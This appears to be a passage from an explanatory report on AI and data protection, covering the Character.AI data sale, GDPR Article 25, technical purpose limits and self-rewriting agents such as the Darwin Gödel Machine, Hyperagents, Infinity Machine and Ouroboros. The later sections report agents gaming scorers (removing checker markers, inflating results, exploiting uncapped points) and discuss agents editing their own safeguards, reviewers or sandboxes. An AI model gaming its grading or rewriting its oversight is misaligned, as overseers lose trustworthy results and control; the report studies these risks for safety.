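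The company did not credit the attorneys general with the exclusion, but their objection was probably a major reason for it, since the earlier plan had included minors' accounts. The court still has to approve the sale, at a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December. Character.AI expects to complete it around the end of the month.

Character.AI denies that the deal is a sale of data to a data buyer. It argues that Smirks and Pangs will run the service, and that existing users would lose their conversations if the chats were not transferred too. This is a good reason to transfer the chats of people who want to keep using the service, but a weaker one for people who left years ago, and it does not justify letting the buyer use the chats for anything else. Smirks and Pangs has promised to maintain Character.AI's privacy standards, but users would be much safer if the court made that promise a condition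 of the sale.

The exclusion for minors also has gaps. Character.AI can exclude only the accounts it knows belong to minors, so a 14-year-old who gave a false age may count as an adult. The attorneys general wanted to protect chats that users wrote as minors, but the company's announcement refers to accounts of users who are under 18. The exclusion could therefore miss chats that a user wrote to a "therapist" at 15 if that user has since turned 18.

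The sale also includes the AI models. If Character.AI trained them on minors' chats, excluding the minors' accounts from the sale would not remove what the models had learned. Jones wants the court to pause the sale until it knows how the company built its models. Excluding the minors' chats from the transfer also does not delete them, and deletion could harm families who need them as evidence against the company.

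Character.AI could read every chat in this archive, so only legal rules could keep a buyer from getting readable copies. The company could have encrypted each user's history with a key kept on that user's devices. Its servers would still have needed the text to compose a reply, but a buyer could not have read the old chats unless the users came back. Character.AI could not have trained on old chats or reviewed them for safety either, and users who lost their devices might have lost their histories.

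### What happens to one message

Suppose an adult in the United States tells a chatbot about a medical diagnosis. What becomes of the message depends on the service and the date:

| Where the user typed it | What happened to the record |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, in a chat deleted on 1 March 2025 | OpenAI's software should have erased it before the court's order |
| ChatGPT, in a chat deleted on 1 June 2025 | OpenAI had to keep it |
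| A business's app with a zero-retention agreement | OpenAI had no record, if its system worked as described |
| Character.AI | It moves to the new owner if the court approves the sale |

OpenAI made the first two users the same promise, and the same software was meant to carry it out. The software had already deleted the first user's data, so no court could recover it. It could not protect the second user because OpenAI controlled it and the court could give OpenAI orders. The Character.AI user had a promise about selling data but no deletion schedule to back it up, and the promise became hard to rely on once the company had creditors to pay.

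The business's customer had the strongest protection against both a court and a buyer, because OpenAI had never collected a record. But if the chatbot gave that customer dangerous advice about the diagnosis, OpenAI would have no record of that either, and the customer would depend on the business having kept a copy.

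## Writing data protection law into software: Article 25 of the GDPR

Character.AI made a privacy promise but had no mechanism to enforce it. Article 25 of the GDPR legally requires organisations to build such mechanisms by designing data protection into a system before it handles anyone's data. Lawyers disagree about how much of the law can be written into software.

### What Article 25 requires, and of whom

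Article 25(1) requires organisations to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to put the data protection principles into effect, both when they plan a system and while they run it. Under Article 25(2), a system may by default process only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. This limits how much data it collects, what it does with them, how long it keeps them and who can access them. An AI office assistant that searches the whole shared drive by default, including the payroll file, would be hard to defend under this rule.

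The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. The EDPB's *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25* (2020) apply it to controllers of any size, and to old systems as well as new ones. Article 25 does not directly bind software makers, or processors, which handle data on a controller's behalf. A company that rents an AI assistant is therefore responsible to the regulator for a program it did not write and may be unable to change. It can still refuse to buy a product that has no way to delete data. If the supplier decides to train on customers' data for its own purposes, it becomes a controller too.

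Bygrave's *Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2017) criticised Article 25 for being unclear to engineers and giving too little incentive to build privacy into systems. The criticism still holds. Ro's *Focus areas when implementing data protection by design and by default* finds that practice is still inconsistent nearly a decade after the regulation's adoption.

Article 25 does not prescribe specific measures. The EDPB's examples range from advanced technology to basic staff training, and include contracts that require processors to minimise data. But the measures must work, and the controller must be able to demonstrate that they do. A technical limit is one way to comply, and may be the only convincing way for an agent that reads thousands of files a day.

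"State of the art", one of two phrases that qualify the duty, means roughly the most effective technology on the market. This standard falls between laboratory research and common practice. It rises over time, so a controller that ignores new technology can fall out of compliance. File permissions and deletion timers clearly meet the standard. The 2025 research version of FIDES, Microsoft's label-tracking agent, probably did not, but a commercial product built on the same idea could.

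The other phrase is "cost of implementation", which includes staff time. A controller may choose the cheaper of two effective measures, but the EDPB does not accept cost as a reason for having no effective measure. A company that cannot afford to run an agent lawfully is therefore not supposed to run it. The paragraph on default settings does not mention cost or the state of the art, but the EDPB considers the same factors there.

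Regulators have fined companies over system design. *Not Hardcoding but Softcoding Data Protection* (Tamò-Larrieux, Mayer and Zihlmann, 2021) mentions a German company that failed to ensure that records such as salary statements were erased. Berlin's regulator fined the company €14.5 million in 2019 because its archive had no way to remove data the company no longer needed. The company challenged the fine in court.

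The law around Article 25 may soon change. The Council of the EU's October negotiating position would keep the GDPR's definition of personal data and clarify pseudonymisation, which makes data harder to link to a person, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). It would also make AI training easier. The campaign group noyb sees "massive loopholes for AI" in the text (*AI*, 2026). The European Parliament must also agree, and its political groups were still far apart in early October, according to Stroebele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026). Until the two institutions agree on a text, the 2016 wording applies.

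The United Kingdom kept Article 25 when it left the EU. At the start of 2026 its version, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), differed from the EU's only in a phrase about certification. A 2025 act adds a duty to consider children's needs when designing online services they are likely to use.

### The case for building purpose limits in

Companies have usually complied with privacy law by checking that what they do with data matches what their privacy policies say. Hahn and Alva (2026), in *Privacy by Architecture Makes AI Compliance Work*, argue that this is not enough for an agent, which may decide what data it needs and act before the user understands what has happened. A purpose such as "assist the user" then permits almost anything. They want purpose limits that are "not merely contractual", so that software restricts:

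- which tools each agent can call
- which datasets and memories it can use
- whether data can move from one context to another, such as from work to home
- which actions need the user's confirmation
- whether anyone can use the outputs for training or analysis

They would also have companies test before launch whether agents read data outside the task or keep data unnecessarily. Users would get a "permission receipt" listing the data an agent read for each task.

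Regulators are taking a similar approach. Hahn and Alva report that the UK Information Commissioner's Office wants agents to collect and process information for clear purposes. The office considers the choice of databases an agent can access fundamental to data minimisation. Hong Kong's regulator also emphasises access controls and continuous risk assessment.

Hahn and Alva ran no experiment, but other people's tests support much of their argument. In *PrivacyPeek*, for example, a privacy instruction in the prompt was only a partial remedy. Hahn and Alva's case for user confirmation is weaker, given how routinely Claude Code's users approved its requests. They also expect privacy features to make products more attractive to buyers, which may be true, but they give no evidence for it.

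### The case against hard-coding

Bert-Jaap Koops and Ronald Leenes argued in 2014, while the GDPR was still a draft, that privacy regulation cannot be hard-coded. Their argument came partly from Leenes's experience working on ENDORSE, an EU-funded project to build software that would help businesses comply with data protection law.

Data protection law is hard to write into software partly because its terms need judgement. Olislaegers (2012), in *Early Lessons Learned in the ENDORSE Project*, explains that legislators deliberately write many rules in open language so that they can cover unforeseen situations. Even a word that seems clear can become uncertain. "Goods" meant physical objects until courts had to decide whether a person could steal electricity. A program using the old definition would not have recognised taking electricity as theft.

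Rules are also hard to write into software because they have exceptions and can conflict. Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues studied a prototype toy robot that photographs its surroundings, recognises a child and plays a suitable song. If the data processing relies on consent, a parent must give it for a young child, but the age limit was 15 in France and 13 in Belgium. Once the child passes that age, the parent's consent no longer counts. The company is therefore likely to store the child's date of birth so that it knows when to ask again, even though the principle of data minimisation is to store less.

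Koops and Leenes concluded that privacy by design should foster the right mindset in the people who build and run systems, rather than try to enforce legal rules automatically. Olislaegers drew a more hopeful lesson from the same project, ENDORSE. In its design, a privacy officer writes each company policy by choosing from menus. One example policy allows the company to transfer a customer's name to Germany to ship an order, with a contract as the legal ground. If the officer picks a vaguer ground, such as "legitimate interest", the software displays an explanation of the case law and the officer decides. A separate program then allows or refuses each request for data according to the finished policies.

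This division of labour answers part of the critique, because people interpret the law when they write the policy and the software only has to apply that policy. An actual rule makes it easier to judge whether the result still deserves to be called purpose limitation.

### One rule in five controls

Suppose a company that sells washing machines tells its customers that it will use their messages only to answer support requests. It has an agent that drafts and sends the replies. Its engineers could translate the promise into five controls:

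1. **Tool permissions.** The agent can read the open request, look up the order, search the repair manuals and send a reply. The harness takes the recipient's address from the request, so the model cannot choose another. The agent has no tool for browsing the web or writing to the sales database.
2. **Data scope.** When a request arrives, the harness obtains a token that covers only that customer's messages and expires when the request closes. An injected instruction cannot make the agent read anyone else's.
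3. **Separate memory.** The agent's notes go into a store that only the support system can open, with a separate section for each customer. The sales team's assistant has its own store.
4. **Training exclusion.** The account that runs model training has no permission to read the messages or the notes. Each message also carries a "support only" label, which anything derived from it inherits, so that the training program can reject copies that turn up elsewhere.
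5. **Deletion timer.** Ninety days after a request closes, a program deletes the messages, the agent's notes, the search index entries and the logs.

The last control is easy to get wrong. If the company keeps each nightly backup for 35 days, a message deleted on day 90 can survive in a backup until day 125. A promise in the privacy notice to delete messages within 90 days would then be false, even though the timer works.

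These controls would stop a good deal of misuse. Sales staff could not search the messages for people about to buy a new machine, and developers could not add the messages to a training set by mistake. Hahn and Alva are right that a sentence in a privacy notice would not prevent either.

But none of the five controls checks the purpose for which data is used. They restrict accounts, places, recipients and dates, which usually correspond to the purpose, but not always. Suppose a customer writes that her machine leaks and that she cannot afford another repair. The agent answers her question, then uses her worry to sell her an extended warranty. It has arguably used her message for marketing, even though it read the right message, used a permitted tool and wrote to the right person.

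The controls can also fail by being too strict. If forty customers report smoke from the same product model, the product safety team ought to know, but it has no access to support messages. The software would block a use that the law probably allows and customers would want.

### What stays uncoded

The engineers cannot settle several questions in advance:

- **What counts as support.** Advice on avoiding another leak surely does. A warranty offer might, if the customer asked about one.
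- **Which other purposes are compatible.** The GDPR's test considers the link between the old and new purposes, the context in which the company collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the consequences for the people concerned, and any safeguards. The smoke reports would probably pass, whereas selling the messages to an advertiser would not.
- **Lawful exceptions.** A customer whose kitchen flooded may sue on day 80, and the timer would destroy the evidence ten days later. A court can also order the company to keep messages, as OpenAI found.
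- **Conflicts between people's rights.** A customer can ask for a copy of her data, but her messages may describe a neighbour's illness. Someone has to decide what to remove.
- **What people do afterwards.** An employee who reads a message on the screen can repeat it to anyone.

Software can still help with exceptions by enforcing a procedure. The company could add a "hold" that pauses deletion for a named customer if two managers approve it, give a reason and set an end date. The program can require two approvals and a date, but it cannot determine whether the reason is good.

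Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues propose "softcoding", in which engineers keep legal settings, such as the 90 days or the age of consent, outside the main program in a document that both people and machines can read. When the law changes, or a device moves from France to Belgium, the program loads different settings. Users and judges can also inspect and challenge the rule, which they can hardly do when it is part of the program code.

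Softcoding is a good answer to the complaint that code is rigid, but it also lets a sales manager weaken a rule as quickly as a lawyer can correct it. It leaves a technical limit in place only if the system controls who may edit the document and prevents the agent itself from editing it.

Koops and Leenes are right that the five controls do not amount to purpose limitation, and that a company which thinks they do will miss the warranty offer and obstruct the safety team. But their preferred remedy, fostering the right attitude to privacy among staff, works less well for agents than it did for the office software of 2014. An agent can read a file when no staff are present, and their attitude does nothing to stop an injected instruction. Human judgement is most useful for setting the limits and reviewing exceptions, while code is most useful for enforcing the limits the rest of the time.

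### Law and code compared

| | Legal rule | Technical limit |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Mostly takes effect after a breach, sometimes years after | Blocks an attempt before the data move |
| Certainty | Depends on the evidence, the regulator and the court | Gives the same result each time, including the same mistake |
| Exceptions | A judge can recognise one that nobody foresaw | Allows only those that someone has programmed |
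| Reach across borders | Can cover foreign companies, but is hard to enforce against one with no office or money in the country | Works wherever the software runs, but stops protecting data that leave it |
| Contestability | People can complain, sue and appeal | People get an error message, unless the operator offers a review |
| Who may change it | A legislature, usually in public and over years | Whoever controls the software, perhaps overnight |

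The clearest advantage of code over legal penalties is that it can prevent a disclosure, whereas a fine cannot make a disclosed diagnosis secret again. Article 25 is meant to give the law some of this advantage by letting regulators act against a badly designed system before it leaks any data. In practice, regulators rarely learn about a system's design until something goes wrong.

National borders cause problems for both the law and software. The GDPR applies to a company outside the EU that offers goods or services to people inside it, but collecting a fine from such a company can be difficult. The toy robot's software runs equally well in Belgium and France, but a fixed consent age of 13 would be correct in Belgium and unlawful in France.

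The last row matters most for anyone deciding whom to trust. The EU's amendments have had to pass through governments and must still pass through the Parliament, with campaigners objecting. But the washing machine company could change its timer from 90 days to 900 without telling anyone, and its customers would then depend on the law to discover the change and force the company to reverse it.

### When a regulator orders the change: Drizly and Alexa

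The United States has no general equivalent of Article 25, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Its orders can require changes to a company's software.

In 2020 an intruder used an executive's account to get into the systems of Drizly, an alcohol delivery company, and copied the personal data of about 2.5 million customers. The FTC's order, which became final in January 2023, required the company to destroy data it did not need, publish a schedule of what it kept and for how long, and strengthen its security. Hahn and Alva take the case to mean that limits on collection and retention are part of basic security, because an intruder cannot steal data that the company has already deleted.

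In 2023, the FTC accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely and of failing to remove the written transcripts from all its databases when parents asked it to delete the recordings. Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million. The settlement required it to delete inactive child profiles and barred it from creating or improving its products, including AI models, with voice data that people had asked it to delete.

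In effect, the two orders imposed a deletion timer and a training exclusion like those in the washing machine example. The transcripts also show why such controls have to apply to every copy of the data. Amazon's delete button did not erase a child's words everywhere they were stored.

Both orders came after the harm, and Drizly's customers did not get their data back. But Drizly's order also bound its chief executive personally, which no software could do. He would have to set up a security programme at certain companies he might run later. This duty continued after Uber, which owned Drizly, closed the service in 2024 and ended any technical limits in Drizly's systems.

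### Binding a trained model to a purpose

The training exclusion is for a company that does not want to train on the messages. But if the company lawfully trains a model on them, someone can reuse the model for a purpose that the people in the data never accepted.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2024) describes a hypothetical case in which psychiatric patients at a university hospital volunteer their medical records and voice recordings for research. The hospital trains a model that predicts depression or anxiety from a person's voice. An insurance company then obtains the model and runs it on calls from applicants, or trains its own model on anonymised recordings shared by the hospital.

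The GDPR does not restrict passing on the model's weights and the dataset if they are truly anonymous. It does apply when the insurer assesses a particular applicant, but Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier point out that applicants often have to consent or go without the insurance. The patients' rights also do little to protect the people harmed, because those people are mostly not the patients whose data trained the model.

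They propose two rules. Under the first, developers and users may train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. Under the second, anyone who trains a model on a dataset must be able to prove what those purposes were and keep to them. Developers of models with a high risk of harmful reuse would also register with a supervisory authority. Their companion article, *Regulating AI with Purpose Limitation for Models* (2024), argues that regulators should focus on the trained model, since data protection law concentrates on the training data.

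Whether software could enforce the first rule depends on where the model is:

| Where the weights are | What software can enforce | How someone could still misuse the model |
|---|---|---|
| On the hospital's own server | Only recordings of current patients go in, and results go only to their doctors | A doctor forwards a result, or the hospital changes the program |
| On another organisation's server, in encrypted form | The weights decrypt only if attestation shows that the server is running the approved program | The organisation feeds the approved program recordings of people who are not patients |
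| Published for download | Almost nothing | Anyone runs the model or trains it further for another purpose |

The second arrangement borrows from Apple's Private Cloud Compute. Attestation can identify the program but not the reason someone is running it. An insurer that owned a clinic could register its applicants as patients and still pass every technical check. Even with the first arrangement, an outsider who could submit enough recordings might use the model's answers to train a copy of it.

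The second rule is easier to support with software. A dataset could carry a signed record of who collected it and why, and the training program could reject any dataset without one. The program could not determine whether "improving patient care" covers a model that ranks patients by cost, and a developer could still use a training program that lacks the check.

The proposal suits the hospital's model much better than a general-purpose one. Developers train large language models on text from millions of sources, written for many different reasons, so a strict reading of the first rule might leave such a model with no permitted use. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier intend their principle to cover generative models too, and would need a looser version for them. The EU governments' position on AI training, by contrast, favours fewer restrictions.

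For specialised models, the proposal is most convincing as a legal duty that software helps to enforce. The hospital could log which organisation ran the model, through which program and on how many recordings. If a clinic with 200 patients had submitted 30,000 voice recordings, a supervisor could check that number against the registered purpose and ask the clinic to explain it.

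## Agents that rewrite their own code: the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors

The hospital's log and the washing machine company's deletion timer work only while nobody rewrites the programs that run them. Since 2025, researchers have built agents designed to rewrite their own programs, which means the agents could also rewrite any data limits in those programs.

### What an agent can change

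Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, divide an agent into the model's weights and the harness around them. Within the harness, they separate text that the model reads, such as prompts and stored notes, from code that runs. Different data limits sit in each layer:

| What the agent edits | Data limits in that layer | What a bad edit does |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Instructions such as "do not open the payroll file" | The model no longer receives the instruction |
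| Memory | Labels and deletion dates on stored data | Data lose their label or outlast their deadline |
| Harness code | Path checks, information-flow rules, approval prompts, deletion timers, logs | The check stops running for every later task |
| Weights | Trained refusals, and the effects of filtering or differential privacy | The model learns data that training was meant to keep out |

File permissions, hypervisors and proxies on other machines can be outside all of these layers. An agent that can edit its harness can delete a line of harness code that protects the payroll file, but it still can't open the file if the operating system denies its account access.

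The word "harness" can obscure this distinction. Wei and colleagues include sandboxes, permissions, storage and logs in the harness, and put only the final scoring of results beyond the agent's reach. Their definition describes many products accurately, but under it, permission to edit "the harness" could include permission to edit the sandbox. Wei and colleagues recommend separate safeguards for what an agent learns, what privileges it has and which consequential actions it takes.

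The four systems below don't change the model's weights. They change the harness instead, which is cheaper than retraining, works with models that a company offers only over the internet, and leaves code that people can compare line by line. An agent that could also edit its own training program might remove protections for its training data, such as the clipping and noise used for VaultGemma.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

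Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, an idea from 2003, is a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can prove this for a realistic AI system. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one simple programming agent, which has a command line and a file editor, and then repeats a loop:

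1. Ordinary code picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A language model reads the parent's test logs and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

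The rule for picking parents favours agents that score well and have few children. An agent's weight in the draw is roughly

*w* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*a* − *m*))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

where *a* is its score between 0 and 1, *m* is the average of the three best scores, and *n* is its number of working children. An agent that scores exactly *m* and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. An agent that scores 0.1 higher but already has one child gets only 0.37. Every agent in the archive keeps some chance of selection, because a weak version may lead to a strong one later.

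This is a sensible way to search, but it doesn't preserve data limits. A version that had dropped a privacy check would stay in the archive as long as it could still write code, and its descendants would lack the check too. Losing the check would affect selection only if the programming tasks happened to test for it.

Over 80 rounds in about two weeks, the Darwin Gödel Machine raised the share of tasks it solved on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, its share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents wrote their changes with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so these results are now dated. The useful changes were ordinary ones, such as editing a few words in a file instead of rewriting all of it, or making several attempts and having a model choose the best. The changes also helped with a different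 model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the original agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

In a side experiment, one version of the agent earned a perfect score by removing markers that a checker relied on, without solving the intended problem.

Zhang and colleagues ran everything in sandboxes with time limits and restricted network access, and recorded every version's ancestry. They found no harmful behaviour. They kept the agents from editing the archive or the selection rule, mainly to save computing power, and want later versions to be able to change both. But they also suggest adding a part that the system cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest.

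Other groups have varied the design. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by all its descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools during a task.

### Hyperagents: editing the editor

The Darwin Gödel Machine proposes changes to its own code by following fixed instructions that its designers wrote for programming. This works because an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at rewriting its own code, which is not necessarily true of an agent that gets better at judging research papers.

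Zhang, Zhao and colleagues removed the fixed instructions in *Hyperagents* (March 2026, revised November). A hyperagent is one editable program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. The first meta agent receives little more than the location of the code and an instruction to modify any part of it.

The team ran each method five times. The table gives median scores on tasks the agents had not seen, where 1 is the best possible paper-review score:

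| | Accepting or rejecting research papers | Designing rewards to train a simulated robot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The same, with instructions rewritten by hand for each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The starting agent scored zero on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, so some of the gain came from learning to use the right one. The difference between the last two rows is not statistically significant, so hyperagents seem to have done about as well as a system that people had adapted by hand, without needing that adaptation.

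A transfer test gives better evidence that the editing procedure itself improved. Zhang and colleagues took meta agents from the runs on papers and robots, stopped them from changing further, and had them build graders for olympiad mathematics. Within 50 attempts, these meta agents raised the score by 0.620 in the median run, while the original meta agent did not raise it. However, when the systems could keep improving themselves for 200 rounds, those that started with transferred meta agents reached 0.640 and those that started with the original reached 0.610, a difference within the noise.

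Without being instructed to, the system added a persistent memory to its own code, a file in which each generation recorded results, explanations and plans for the next. In the experiment, this file held only notes about benchmarks. An office agent that created such a file could put personal data in it, and a deletion timer that covers only the stores its engineers knew about would leave that data in place, much as Amazon's delete button left the Alexa transcripts.

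*Hyperagents* keeps the scoring program, test data, underlying model and number of rounds fixed. It also fixes the selection rule, except in one side experiment that let the agents rewrite it. The agents developed sensible selection methods but did no better than the hand-written rule. The longer-term aim is to let agents change the scoring, then the environment in which the code runs, and eventually the hardware, though a sandbox's strength depends on those last two.

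For now, the agents run in containers with a restricted workspace, limits on time and memory, and no general access to outside networks. The team logs every prompt, tool call and code change, and has published the logs. Zhang and colleagues write that such safeguards "may become increasingly strained or infeasible" as these systems grow more capable, because the systems could change faster than people can audit them. They also acknowledge that hiding the final test tasks does not stop an agent from gaming the training score.

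### The Infinity Machine: a kernel outside the agent's reach

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that comes close to having the unmodifiable part suggested in 2025. Ganesan, an independent researcher, ran it for about a week in October on problems whose answers a program can check or compare with data. It found four new results in quantum information.

The system has two parts, a genome and a kernel. The agent may propose changes to the genome, which contains its prompts, tools, skills, accumulated lessons and the meta agent's own procedure. It cannot write to the kernel, which contains the scoring programs, hidden test data, version history, budget and rules for accepting changes. Ganesan's rule is to put anything the agent may legitimately want to change in the genome and "whatever would let it change its own grade" in the kernel.

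Several technical limits keep data on the right side of this boundary:

- Every agent that proposes a solution, and every scoring program, runs in a fresh sandbox.
- The network is off by default. When the system chooses its own problems, the agents that survey the literature and audit the task get access.
- The main file system is read-only, and so are any large datasets.
- The sandbox never mounts credentials, kernel code, scoring programs or hidden test data.

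Mounting a file store makes it reachable from inside the sandbox. An unmounted file has no address there, so the agent's code cannot open it without first escaping the sandbox. This is much stricter than Claude Code's standard sandbox, which leaves credential files readable by default. The kernel also keeps its own record of tool calls, which an agent cannot change by rewriting its own log.

A proposed change to the genome has to pass a gate:

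1. The meta agent submits one edit, with its evidence and a prediction of what the edit will fix.
2. The kernel checks that the edit touches at most 12 files, all in the genome. If a kernel file differs by a single byte, the kernel rejects the edit before any testing.
3. The kernel tests the new version on three tasks whose results the meta agent may use and two that are held back. The score may not fall by more than 0.03 on either set, and the cost may not exceed 1.5 times that of the current version.
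4. If the score rises by more than 0.3, the edit waits for a person to review it.

The last rule is useful even in a system meant to improve itself, because a sudden jump in score is often a sign that the agent has found a flaw in the scoring. The rule lets a person look for one before the change takes effect.

The gate protects the kernel's files better than it protects data in general. Its five tasks are small programming problems, such as reading a table file and packing items into bins. None tests how the agent handles confidential data, so an edit that made the agent copy private records into its notes could pass. Small drops in the score can also add up, because the gate compares each new version only with the current one. Ten accepted edits that each lowered the score by the permitted 0.03 would lower it by 0.3 in total.

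Adding tests for leaks would help, but it would take a great many to give much assurance. For one proposed edit and *m* fresh test tasks, the bound that Wei and colleagues derive becomes

Δ ≤ Δ̂ + √(2 ln(1/δ) / *m*)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here Δ̂ is the measured increase in the rate of leaks and Δ is the true increase. Suppose the tests find no increase at all. To be 95% sure that the true increase is at most one percentage point, the gate would need about 60,000 tasks. The bound is cautious, and a sharper method would need fewer. But an unmounted payroll file stays out of reach after any edit to the genome, without a single test.

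Only one edit that the system derived itself reached the gate. It was a set of four lessons from earlier runs, including advice not to repeat searches that had already failed. The score rose from 0.927 to 0.944 on the first set of tasks and stayed at 1.000 on the second, but the cost doubled, so the kernel rejected the edit. All the discoveries therefore came from the original genome, and no edit tested the rule against touching kernel files.

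### Where the grading failed

Making the scoring program read-only does not make it correct. Ganesan reports four cases in which agents exploited a lenient one, usually within a single round:

- An agent asked to build the smallest possible adding network reported one parameter where the true count was five. It had moved the others into the program as constants.
- On a problem about quantum codes, the formula for partial credit gave a failed answer a higher score than a confirmed one.
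- Agents searching for planets, which show up as small dips in a star's light, submitted dips of 500% to 1,200%. No star can lose more than all of its light.
- After a repair, an agent noticed that two categories of planet claim had no cap on points, and submitted 279 of them.

These agents changed only their submissions, as their task required, and none wrote to the kernel. Of 104 recorded runs, 39 beat their starting solution. In eight of those, at least part of the gain came from a scoring fault that Ganesan later fixed. In two of the four cases, the agent had described the loophole in its own notes or final message, so Ganesan recommends reading the notes as an easy way to catch such problems.

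Every check missed another fault. In three runs, the system chose its own problem and wrote its own scoring program. Before using that program, the kernel tested it on known cases, and a second agent tried to get invalid answers past it. A third agent, which never saw the program, checked the final result. In the first run, these checks correctly rejected a task that relied on an outdated record.

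In the second run, the task was to sort 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible, but the scoring program gave worse solutions higher scores. A poor solution with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record of 180 scored 0.455, and a record-breaking 179 would have scored 0.364. The checks tested whether the program accepted valid answers, but not whether it ranked better ones higher. No agent found a solution with 179, so the mistake did no damage. Ganesan had made the same mistake by hand on a chip-design task.

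Ganesan saw no attempt to escape a sandbox or read hidden data, but did not search the logs systematically, so attempts could have gone unnoticed. The agent cannot change the kernel, but Ganesan changed it by hand several times, and some of those changes were decisive for the results.

### Ouroboros: written principles and model reviewers

The first three systems worked on benchmarks and research problems, but Ouroboros also talks to the public. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes an instance called Hope, which by 6 August had run for 161 days and dealt with about 3,600 people by web chat, voice, email and other channels. It had also made 1,085 recorded changes to its own program. For example, when people pointed out that it sometimes sent the same message twice, it traced the fault and added a check for duplicates.

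Some controls, including a supervisor program and a spending cap, are outside the part that Hope edits. The supervisor starts and stops the agent, and handles the operator's emergency stop command before the agent can process it. Messages from the public cannot directly trigger code changes.

Most of the control over self-modification comes from review. Hope has a written constitution, which the harness loads for every task. One principle forbids using the agent's freedom of action to get round the review of changes, and another requires several language models to review each change. The procedure combines ordinary code with those models' judgement:

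1. Ordinary code checks the proposed change and computes a fingerprint of it.
2. A panel of language models reviews the change against the constitution.
3. Ordinary code computes the fingerprint again and stops if anything has changed since the review.
4. If enough reviewers have taken part and the panel has not blocked the change, it becomes part of the program.

The fingerprint is a technical limit because it reliably prevents the agent from showing reviewers one change and installing another. The panel's verdict is probabilistic, like that of Claude Code's auto mode. The owner also chooses how much the agent may edit. One mode blocks changes to the agent's program, another protects the files that govern it, and a third lets the agent edit those files if the reviewers approve. The code that runs the reviews is in the same repository, so in the third mode a change that persuades the reviewers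 could weaken the review of later ones.

This matters more for Hope than for the other systems because Hope receives private messages. It keeps them out of public logs but can use some of their content in non-public reasoning. Hope edits the repository containing the code that selects what the model sees from memory, so a mistaken change could mix private material with public material.

Hope can also switch to a different company's language model. Razzhigaev and colleagues worry that the new model might refuse fewer harmful requests, be easier to attack or cost far more, and they treat a switch as a configuration change that needs an audit trail. Switching also creates a privacy risk, because users' messages then go to another company and a zero-retention agreement with the first provider would not cover them.

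The evidence for the controls is mixed. Reviewers recently blocked 63.5% of proposed changes, so they don't simply approve everything. But a high rate could also mean that the agent makes many poor proposals or that the reviewers raise many false alarms. Nobody has measured how many harmful changes they approved, which matters more. Razzhigaev and colleagues warn that the reviewers may share blind spots with the agent. The review of how a change affects the rest of the program is also optional.

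Razzhigaev and colleagues report no case in which Hope resisted a shutdown. They do report that isolation failed in earlier benchmark runs, which used the operator's own home directory, so an agent could put files on the real desktop. Later versions use separate folders, but the researchers say complete isolation still needs a stronger sandbox.

### Who can write to the limit?

| | Who can change the limits | What enforces them | Evidence that they held |
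|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The researchers | Sandboxes, time limits and human monitoring | The researchers found no harmful behaviour |
| Hyperagents | The researchers, though one experiment opened the selection rule to the agents | Containers without general network access, and human oversight | Published logs, which outsiders can audit |
| Infinity Machine | The operator | Sandboxes, unmounted files, a byte-by-byte check of the kernel, and human review of large gains | No escape attempts noticed, but no systematic search for them |
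| Ouroboros | The owner and, in one mode, the agent with the reviewers' approval | A supervisor for stopping and a cap on spending; model reviewers for most changes to code | No recorded resistance to shutdown, but one isolation failure |

The Infinity Machine has the clearest boundary of the four systems. Its most important data limits do not depend on anyone judging an edit, because the confidential files are not present where the edited code runs. Ouroboros has been tested for much longer and under more realistic conditions, but it relies most on judgement and is the only one that handles private messages from the public.

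The evidence for all four is thin, because it is mostly that nobody noticed a problem. A harder test would be to hide a fake credential outside the sandbox, instruct a capable model to get it by any change to its own code, and count the successful attempts. None of the four papers describes such a test in its discussion of safety. The agents in these experiments were trying to raise a score or improve a service, so they had little reason to look for anyone's data.

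## Whether a limit can survive inside a program that edits itself

In all four systems, the researchers kept some controls where the agent could not edit them. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) gives a mathematical argument that no limit can be guaranteed without such controls. A program that can rewrite every part of itself can rewrite both a safety rule and the code that protects it.

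### Every part within reach

The argument concerns an idealised program that carries a complete description of itself, so that it can reconstruct its own source code without help. It runs in rounds. In each round it reads its source code *e*, simulates itself for at most *T* steps, evaluates the result, and writes a successor *e*′, which the computer runs next:

*e*′ = M(V(f_T(*e*)))

Here f_T is the simulator, V is the evaluator and M is the modifier. The program stores all three, so a successor can have different ones.

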